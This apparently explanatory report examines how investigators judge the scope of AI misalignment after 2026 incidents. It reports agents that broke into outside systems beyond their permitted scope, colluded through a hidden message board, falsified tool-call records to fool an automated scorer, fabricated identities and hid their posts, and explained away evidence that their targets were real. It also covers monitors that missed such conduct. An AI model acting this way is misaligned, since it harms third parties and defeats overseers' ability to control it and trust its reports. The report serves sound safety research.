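# Investigating how far misalignment extends after an AI model is caught in one harmful attempt

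## What one caught attempt leaves unknown

An AI model is misaligned when it competently pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. Developers test for misalignment before they release a model and monitor for it afterwards, and sometimes they catch a model misbehaving, for example by entering a computer without permission or falsifying a result. They then know about one run or group of runs, called the *caught episode*. They do not yet know the *scope* of the misalignment, which is how far it extends beyond that episode to other copies of the model, related models, other situations, and harmful plans the model never carried out.

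The problem became practical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, the government body that tests advanced models) each disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or organisations. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had argued earlier that a developer can learn a great deal from a model it catches trying to escape. One of them later regretted how little research had followed.

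### Agents, copies and training

The models in these cases are language models working as *agents*. Software carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results, and the model then takes its next step, often continuing for hours without human intervention. A *transcript* of the run records the instructions, the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. The reasoning, which the model writes out before it acts or answers, is called the *chain of thought*. Investigators rely heavily on it, although a model can leave out considerations that affected what it did.

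A developer can run one model as thousands of *instances* at the same time. Every instance has the same weights, the numbers set by training, so instances differ only in what each has read and done in its own run and in the randomness of text generation. A developer that catches one instance breaking into a server therefore learns something about all of them, because they share the same *disposition*, a tendency to act in a certain way when circumstances prompt it. A bank learns little about its other clerks from catching one stealing.

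A model's dispositions come from training, and investigators can search its training history. Developers save *checkpoints*, which are versions of the model from particular points in training. Much of the later training is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model tries tasks and is adjusted towards whatever scored well. If cheating scored well, training strengthens cheating. *Sibling models*, which share a base, training data or training environments with the caught model, may have picked up the same habit, and a checkpoint from early enough in training may be free of it.

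### The questions of scope

After catching a model in one harmful attempt, the developer has to find out why the model acted, whether other instances took part, which other models share the disposition, and what else the model would have done.

The model's motive is the most important unknown, because it determines where to look next. A developer that thinks the model was confused will check the instructions it was given. If the developer suspects the model has a persistent goal, it has to review the model's earlier work, including work that looked good at the time.

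Investigators can partly determine from records whether other instances took part, since instances that exchange messages usually leave traces. But identical models in similar situations also tend to reason alike, so several can arrive at the same plan without any contact. The developer may also be selling a sibling of the caught model to the public, or using that sibling to write the code for the next model, and has to decide quickly whether to stop.

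It is hardest to establish what the model would have done in other situations. One attempt shows only the harm that the situation allowed and that was useful to the model. An agent that stole one password may have stopped there because it would not have gone further even if doing so were useful, or because one password was enough.

The raw frequency of harmful attempts is a poor guide to how far a model's misalignment extends, because it depends both on how strongly the model tends towards the behaviour and on how often it met circumstances that would prompt it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic later rebuilt elements of the incidents as a test, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action in most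 runs.

### One action, three explanations

Suppose a company asks an agent to finish a slow data-processing job by morning. A monitoring service keeps stopping the job because it uses too much memory. The agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, uses it to log in, and switches the monitoring service off. The job finishes at four, and an engineer notices the next day.

Perhaps the agent misunderstood its situation because it believed an outdated note in the same folder, which described the machine as a practice copy that anyone could alter. If so, the behaviour would extend to situations with similarly misleading cues. Any instance that read the note would probably do the same, and quite different models from other companies might too. Correcting the note would end the behaviour, and there would be no reason to expect hidden plans.

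Alternatively, the agent may have had good reason to think the machine was real and off limits, but carried on because the job was unfinished. A reckless drive to complete the task would make trouble likely wherever an obstacle blocks the way and a forbidden shortcut is available. Correcting the note would change little, but the agent would have no use for the password if the job had enough memory. Other models trained in the same RL environments may share this drive, because those environments rewarded finishing. Such an agent might even hide what it had done if it expected a grader to mark it down, but its motive would end once the task was complete.

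A hidden hostile aim could leave the same log entry. In this case, the agent wanted the monitor off so that it or another instance could later act unobserved, and it used the slow job as an excuse. It would look for such openings even in tasks that present no obstacle, and the investigators should expect preparations beyond the one they found. Other instances would share the aim and have a reason to help. The agent would also behave well wherever it suspected a test, so if the developer reran the episode and saw no misbehavior, that would be weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a merely confused agent.

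The same log entry could therefore come from a case that can be fixed by deleting a note or from one that requires withdrawing the model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post arguing for a field of "model forensics" to deal with such cases, says that a bad action alone does not establish misalignment. It adds that researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. That record is a reason for patience with any single case, but it covers past models in mostly artificial settings, and one of the 2026 investigations replaced a benign explanation with a worse one.

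### Three cases from 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran a large number of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by the permitted route. While looking for ways to cheat, they discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets, and gained control of some of its servers. Most of these agents were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI at first reported that the agents were trying to get the benchmark's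 solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic announced three incidents on July 30 and a fourth on September 9, involving four Claude models and seven runs. All occurred during capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the model must break into a target and retrieve hidden data. The prompts contained the false statement that Claude had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research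 model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

AISI, by contrast, had opened the internet connection on purpose, to test the models' full capabilities. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one security challenge. Ten included unsanctioned actions on the live internet, nearly all of them by Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Later agents discovered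 and reused accounts that this agent had left behind. AISI cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

Mythos 5 appears in two of these cases and behaved differently in each. In its own transcripts, Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. In AISI's tests, the same model fabricated identities and covered up what it had posted. The two findings do not contradict each other, because Anthropic's September assessment leaves the AISI incident for separate study. But anyone who had concluded from Anthropic's handful of runs that the model does not conceal its actions would have generalized too far.

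The three cases together do not prove a general tendency, though there is fair evidence that the problem is not peculiar to one firm. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers in May 2026, including escapes from test environments and fabricated results. This is weaker evidence about motive, because the three cases also took place in similar circumstances. All were hacking exercises with the usual filters against cyberattacks switched off, and in many of the runs the permitted route to success was closed or seemed to be.

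### What Anthropic's cases can teach about deception

In July, Anthropic first attributed the incidents almost entirely to a misunderstanding. The prompt had told Claude it was in a simulation, so, on this account, Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew that explanation. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and *biased reasoning*, which means reading evidence selectively in ways that justify an action already favoured. Mythos 5 repeatedly explained away plentiful evidence that it was on the real internet.

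This revision also makes two of the explanations harder to tell apart. A model bent on finishing its task benefits from believing that nothing around it is real, so its misunderstanding may result from its recklessness. If so, correcting the false belief in one run would do little for the next, where the model could form a different false belief.

The company's conclusion about the remaining explanation did not change. It found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Taken at face value, these findings are reassuring, but they also limit what the cases can show about a deliberately deceptive model. As far as anyone could tell, the models were not trying to defeat an investigation. They had no evident reason to falsify the chains of thought that investigators read, and no known secret to keep when questioned. A model with a hidden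 aim would have a reason to distort both its chain of thought and its answers. Methods that work on a reckless model may therefore fail on a deceptive one, and the July account shows that even a reckless model's stated beliefs can mislead a developer for several weeks.

The phrase "found no goal" is also hard to interpret. How strongly such a finding counts as evidence against a hidden goal depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Anthropic's incidents cannot be used to estimate that likelihood because nobody knows whether those models had hidden goals.

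### METR's proposal

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. "Propensity" is close in meaning to "disposition". *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post from a team at AISI, uses it for what models will try to do rather than what they can do. According to The Decoder, METR groups its questions into those about the scope and character of the misbehaviour and those about its root cause.

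To establish an incident's scope and character, METR would have investigators determine which models were involved, under what conditions it occurred and which safeguards were active. These details affect whether the findings apply to other situations. For example, a break-in that happened with the filters off may be weak evidence about a product that ships with them on.

Investigators should then ask how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. Anthropic's research model revised its view of its surroundings and stopped, while Mythos 5 noted early that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself to publish it. A transcript that recorded only the final action would not show this difference.

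METR also asks whether the agent took active steps to deceive people. The OpenAI agents put great effort into falsifying their own records, but in the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined, they were always trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. That fits a drive to pass the test better than a plan against the developer, although this inference relies on what the agents wrote.

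One caught attempt also leaves unknown whether different instances of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have been willing to do something more severe under different circumstances. Investigators can't answer the second question from records of the episode, because it concerns events that did not happen. They have to create those circumstances and run the model in them. Another question in the proposal is whether the incident belongs to a broader pattern of similar ones.

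Investigators still need to establish what caused the misbehaviour, including whether they can trace it to particular RL runs that reinforced it and whether it emerged suddenly or unexpectedly. They also need to know whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address those causes. Closing a hole in the test environment prevents the same incident from happening again, but it may leave the model's underlying disposition unchanged.

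To answer these questions, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search training data for similar earlier incidents. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and accepts narrower ones to get basic facts out sooner.

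The OpenAI investigation was of the narrower kind. On July 29, METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six closely matched questions in the proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out the questions that reach furthest beyond the episode, which concerned the broader pattern, the willingness to do worse, and the origins in training. This limited what Wijk and colleagues could conclude. OpenAI had said publicly that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training as early as May, and one researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators could pursue neither lead. They also could not question the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. The Indian Express'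 *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* contrasted the one week that the outside investigators examined with the two months over which the agents had been active.

Anthropic has agreed to wider terms. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information. This access lasts for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. The investigation was under way by October, though Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that such access remains voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate.

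## Reading the records, and how they can mislead

Investigators start with what the model did and what it wrote while doing it. The run in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package contains nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic numbers each passage of reasoning by the action that follows it, so an analyst can compare a harmful step with what the model wrote just before taking it. Investigators can also check the transcripts against logs kept by other parties. For example, Hugging Face reported that it shut the OpenAI agents out on July 13, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' transcripts agreed.

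An agent's commands show what it did, but most evidence of what it knew comes from its chain of thought. One of the OpenAI agents noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Someone who read only the commands could not tell these agents from ones that thought they had permission.

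Most of the evidence about motive also came from the chain of thought. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. The model found an interest in the automatic scorer in 97 cases. It judged that this was the main motive for about 60 agents and that about 30 mainly wanted task solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check the classifications closely, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

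Some of these passages deserve more trust than others. An agent has no obvious reason to make up an admission that it is breaking the rules, but it might write that its target is only a simulation whether or not the evidence supports this, because the claim gives it permission to attack. Sometimes the agent's actions provide evidence that doesn't depend on what it wrote. In Anthropic's fourth incident, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried eight times to exit the task before it looked for other ways to finish. Anthropic pointed to those attempts in explaining why this incident worries it less than the other three.

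### What Anthropic thought Claude believed

In its July 30 report, Anthropic treated Claude's stated beliefs as its actual beliefs. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target alone would not have given the model reason to think something was wrong. Mythos 5 had also given reasons for believing that the systems were part of the exercise. It did not recognise the certificate authorities that vouched for the sites it reached, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged them. When real security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed. But the company called the false belief arguably reasonable, and on that basis it attributed the incidents mainly to a faulty test set-up.

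Anthropic went back to the same transcripts for its September 9 assessment and read them differently. Mythos 5 had described the outputs it received as part of the simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question of whether they were simulated 27% of the time. It clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of cases. At action 81 it remarked that PyPI's bot protection looked like the real internet, but by the next action it was again fairly confident that the internet was simulated. In five other places it responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way, though never when the step was harmful. Once online, it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, even though its plan came to include searching for cryptocurrency, an unlikely part of a capture-the-flag task.

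Anthropic backed up this rereading by questioning the model and rerunning it from edited transcripts, then withdrew the July claim. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. It had begun its review on July 23, identified the three incidents the next day and published within a week.

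In July, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 had made an understandable mistake. It now thinks the mistake was one that suited the model, but it does not accuse the model of lying, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The chain of thought alone is not enough to determine which reading is right, because a model could write the same sentences in either case.

In July, Anthropic also saw reason for cautious optimism about more advanced models because the internal research model had stopped its attack, though the company warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the transcript of that run, the model continued the attack in most reruns. The July report had described the original run correctly, but one run was too little evidence of what the model tends to do.

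A model's stated reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as people, especially when a monitor accepts the model's account of its situation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because they accepted its claim that everything around it was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

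Even so, Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, since researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The OpenAI case gives some support for this. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, yet a search found none that planned to manipulate their own chain of thought. Wijk and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that the agents may not have cared who read it because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, the value of this evidence depends on how a developer trains its models, and rewarding reasoning that looks good could destroy that value.

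### Incidents that a search does not find

Even a correct reading covers only the transcripts that someone has collected. Anthropic's first review used AI agents to search 141,006 runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The review missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and one contained the Opus 4.6 break-in. This was the last of the four incidents to be discovered, although it had happened first, in January.

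A weak search can miss many more harmful attempts than it catches. If there were *N* attempts and the search catches each one with probability *d*, then on average it catches *dN* and misses (1 − *d*)*N*, or (1 − *d*)/*d* missed attempts for each one caught. If *d* is 0.2, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or four, so a developer that has caught four attempts should expect to have missed about sixteen.

| Share of attempts the search catches (*d*) | Missed per caught attempt | Missed for every four caught |
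|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 76 |

With so few cases, the true number could be well above or below the average. The ratio also doesn't help a developer that has found nothing. If there were five attempts and *d* is 0.2, the search will miss all five about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

A more serious problem is that some attempts are easier to catch than others. Suppose there are ten careless attempts and ten concealed ones, and the search catches 90% of the careless attempts but only 10% of the concealed ones. The developer finds nine careless attempts and one concealed attempt. It may conclude that its models hardly ever hide what they do, although half of all the attempts were concealed, including nine of the ten it missed. The caught attempts would mislead it about the character of the misalignment as well as its extent.

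After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking and transcripts from RL environments. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

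Finding four out of four is a rough test of the search. If the search catches each incident independently with probability *d*, the chance of catching all four is *d* to the fourth power. When *d* is 0.2, that chance is less than 0.2%, so a search that poor would be very unlikely to find all four. When *d* is 0.5, the chance is about 6%, which is low but possible, and we would then expect the search to have missed about four more incidents.

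The test is also easier than it looks, because Anthropic designed the wider search after it knew about all four incidents, and because incidents that someone has already found are likely to be easier to find. The first pass looked for internet access, so it could have set aside a transcript in which Claude did something harmful entirely within Anthropic's own systems. The result is good evidence that the transcripts searched contained few other break-ins of this kind, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

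The investigators at OpenAI could measure how much they were missing because they also had a copy of the agents' message board. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for traces of the intrusion. The investigators and OpenAI traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that this set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simpler, broader search that brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They did not learn that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of the record until they received the larger set.

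### Lost and falsified records

Ordinary repairs erased some of the evidence. In early July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the software store where they were leaving messages. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on July 6, which deleted every message. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before that date.

Most of the later transcripts also lack short stretches of activity, partly because an agent's working environment sometimes reset and erased the record of what it had just done. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test against known times, the estimates were typically about 12 seconds off, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the apparent order in which two agents made a discovery, and so change which agent seems to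 have learned from the other.

The copy of the message board may not be complete. OpenAI collected it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran the store. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but none of the attempts they saw succeeded. They think significant alteration is unlikely, although they had no transcripts from the days when tampering would have been easiest.

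In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified some of their tool calls (the commands an agent issues and the results it receives), so those parts of the transcripts do not match what happened. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had solved their tasks, although OpenAI was not running this check. At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around half.

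The count of 96 is probably too low. An earlier search for deception missed the falsified tool calls entirely, and the later search that found them still missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of falsification, but they could not rule out subtler examples. They argue that agents capable of erasing all evidence of their tampering would probably have left some partly successful attempts along the way, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable for agents that were learning by trial and error over a few days, but it would carry less weight for a model that already knew how to hide its tampering.

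It helped the investigators that the agents did not tamper with their reasoning. Several wrote excitedly in the chain of thought when a test worked, so the reasoning revealed what the record of actions concealed. To deceive investigators, an agent would have to falsify both or avoid writing down its intentions. METR called for developers to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure in its October 6 post, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*. Staff from METR and Redwood later reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during three weeks of testing.

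### AI models as analysts

People could not have read all this material in the time available, because many of the OpenAI transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The investigators had AI agents go through the transcripts, using an estimated $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, and wrote well over a thousand pages.

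The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten passages, but only three to six were genuine. Wijk and colleagues expect other errors remain, and they think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

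GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had worded the description to make the change look harmless. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another analysis agent suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

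This bias matters most for the reassuring findings. The conclusion that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people came largely from GPT-5.6 Sol's searches and its summary of the results, and an analyst that sympathised with the agents would be expected to write such a summary. OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression, which supports the conclusion somewhat. Their own scans for severe deception had found nothing notable but were still under way. The finding that agents falsified their records is more reliable, because a charitable reader is more likely to overlook misconduct than to invent it.

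The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. The model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading hundreds of transcripts about cooperating agents might have prompted it to do so again. The investigators noticed no specific lies but were not confident they would have detected any.

The investigators say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI, and GPT-5.6 Sol, working under their direction, found the falsified records. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it concludes that the idea of people having their own AI to counter a rogue AI fell short in this real-world test. The case does show that the choice of analyst matters. A model from another developer would be less likely to share the suspect's dispositions. Investigators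 could also plant transcripts with known misbehaviour among the real ones and count how many the analyst reports, to estimate *d*. An analyst that recognised the planted transcripts could still defeat this check.

Anthropic had a similar problem because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and AI graders classified much of the evidence in the September assessment. Staff designed the graders and read the passages they flagged, but could not verify every judgement. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. If a grader is equally over-lenient in both conditions, each percentage will be wrong, but the difference between the conditions will still show up.

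### What outsiders could see and publish

The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They had planned for two, and the company invited them back twice. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and could request more data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreement limited them to seven questions and let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the chain of thought, down from more than a hundred in the private version. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

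Critics complained that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. They pointed out that the questions left out the wider pattern of misbehaviour and its origins, and that the investigators had to rely on one of the suspect models for analysis. Some also refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite the same people back after the next incident.

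The concern about a wider pattern soon gained support. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a September Reuters story in The Straits Times, mentions that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had not disclosed this until Reuters reported it. One question the agreement excluded was whether the agents had used the message board to attack targets other than Hugging Face.

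METR accepted these terms partly because its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that these concerns influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Speed was another reason. On August 3 they asked OpenAI for broader data, but offered to proceed with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, and supplied the larger set of transcripts only after both sides had found how little the first set covered.

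The critics are right that the agreement kept the investigators from answering important questions. Their published findings are easier to trust, because OpenAI let them report that hundreds of its agents had joined an attack and that dozens had falsified their records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's own 37-page report left out the prompt it had given the agents. The investigators do not reproduce the prompt either, but they report that it clearly restricted each agent to one intended vulnerability, so the agents had been told the limits. The tone and emphasis of the investigators' report deserve more caution, because outsiders cannot tell how much the editing softened them.

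METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents has wider terms, but no findings from it appear to be public yet. If the initial eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, they ended in early November. METR's list of updates, with entries up to November 5, contains no report on the incidents, but it also omits the August report on OpenAI, so a report may exist that isn't listed. METR published a study of Anthropic on November 5, but as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out, that study concerns the pace of the company's research and is separate from the break-in inquiry. For now, the September account of why Claude acted as it did rests on Anthropic's analysis of its own models.

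## Questioning the model and replaying the episode

Anthropic still had the models from its incidents, so its researchers could return a model to any moment of a run and see what it would say or do. Investigators can't do this with a person, but it works with a model because an instance carries almost nothing from one step to the next except the text in front of it, called its *context*. A fresh copy given the transcript up to a certain action is in nearly the same position as the original was just before that action.

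### The two procedures

To question a model, researchers cut the transcript off at a chosen point, add a message from a human, and record the reply. The model responds as if someone had interrupted its run. Each reply comes from a separate copy of the run, so researchers can ask about the same moment many times without one answer influencing the next. Anthropic mostly asked whether the systems were real and whether the model was causing harm, along with some open-ended questions about what was going on.

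*Resampling* tests what the model does. Researchers again cut off the transcript, usually shortly before a harmful action, and make one change to it. They might insert a security certificate that only a real website would have, or replace a real company's name with an invented one. They then have the model continue both the edited and unedited transcripts many times, because text generation is partly random. An AI grader checks whether the model takes the harmful action in each continuation. If the edit lowers the rate of harmful actions from 70% to 20%, the change mattered to the model's decision, but if the rate stays at 70%, the model was probably not acting on whatever the researchers changed.

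Some of these replays cover a single step. In longer ones, the model issues commands that must return results. Nobody can reconnect it to the company it attacked, so Anthropic had another Claude model make up plausible results. Researchers can also *prefill* the model's reasoning, which means writing the first sentence and letting the model continue.

### What Mythos 5 said when asked

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. Researchers separately showed fresh instances each tool result from the PyPI run and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the results to be real. During the episode, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1% of cases.

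The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fresh instances were answering a direct question, while the 1% counts remarks that the model made unprompted. Some of the gap must come from that difference. But during the episode, Mythos 5 had described most of the same results as simulated, so something in the run was pushing its judgement the other way. This makes ignorance a poor explanation, and it means the behaviour could reappear in places where the model is able to tell what is real.

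The answers also depended heavily on when the researchers asked. They paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, at around action 70, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

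Part of this pattern may come from the software, which replaces the older part of a transcript with a summary when the transcript grows too long for the model to read. Acknowledgements fell to almost zero after the first summary and rose back to about 40% after the second, although the facts had not changed. An investigator who questioned the model at only one point could therefore have reached very different conclusions about what it believed, depending on when they asked.

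Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read (27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise). Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with humans. That is plausible, but calling the note private also hints that there is something to confess, which may have produced some of the extra admissions. The model was slightly less likely to admit harm just after a dangerous action than just after a harmless one (13% compared with 17%). Anthropic considers neither effect large.

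The replies to confrontation are harder to excuse. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the concession and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%, although it had received no new information except the question. These contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believes, but they don't show which are false.

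### What changed its words and what changed its actions

If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it thought the internet was simulated, then evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this at two points before the model had done serious harm: action 58, when it was still exploring the systems it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to settle on the PyPI plan. Researchers edited the preceding tool results to include signs of either a real system or a fake one.

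At action 67, edits that gave the model evidence of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its test environment about as often whichever evidence it saw, in roughly 45% of replays from action 67 and between 74% and 89% from action 58. In one replay, it noted that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and proceeded anyway.

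The researchers then tried a blunter edit, adding a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation. With this line added, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

So the model did respond to the fact that a target was real, but only when it could not dispute that fact. We should expect it not to respond when the evidence is strong but deniable. Most evidence in real work is like that, because real servers are rarely labelled as not being part of an exercise.

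Reminders about permission became less effective within a few turns. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When Mythos 5 read it immediately before acting, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. That rate fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns came in between, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction, and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

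This suggests that long tasks are riskier than short ones, and that a rule at the top of the instructions may have little effect by the thousandth action. Anthropic did not test gaps longer than three turns, so nobody knows whether the effect of a reminder levels off at 40% or keeps falling. Two natural remedies are to repeat the rule just before each risky step or to have separate software block the step. Anthropic tried blocking in a small number of replays. When blocked, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which the software usually blocked too, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company.

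The later study of the AISI incident makes the finding about blunt statements look less reassuring. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found Mythos 5 continued its attack on the open-source project even after researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It often acknowledged that it could cause harm but carried on. When Anthropic replayed that run from one point, the model began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

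The two results come from different transcripts with different targets and wording, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But a developer that had studied only the PyPI run might have wrongly expected a clear statement of the facts to stop Mythos 5 in the next case too.

### Opus 4.7 and permission

When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether the company it had attacked, a near-namesake of its fictional target, was a real operating company, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation to access the company's system. When asked a more open question, it gave as the most likely explanation that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

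The prompt had not said which systems were in scope, so it wasn't absurd for the model to assume that this one was. But the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays of the key moments. When researchers followed up by asking who exactly had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission.

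Anthropic then edited the transcript in several ways and counted how often the model went on to touch the company's system.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
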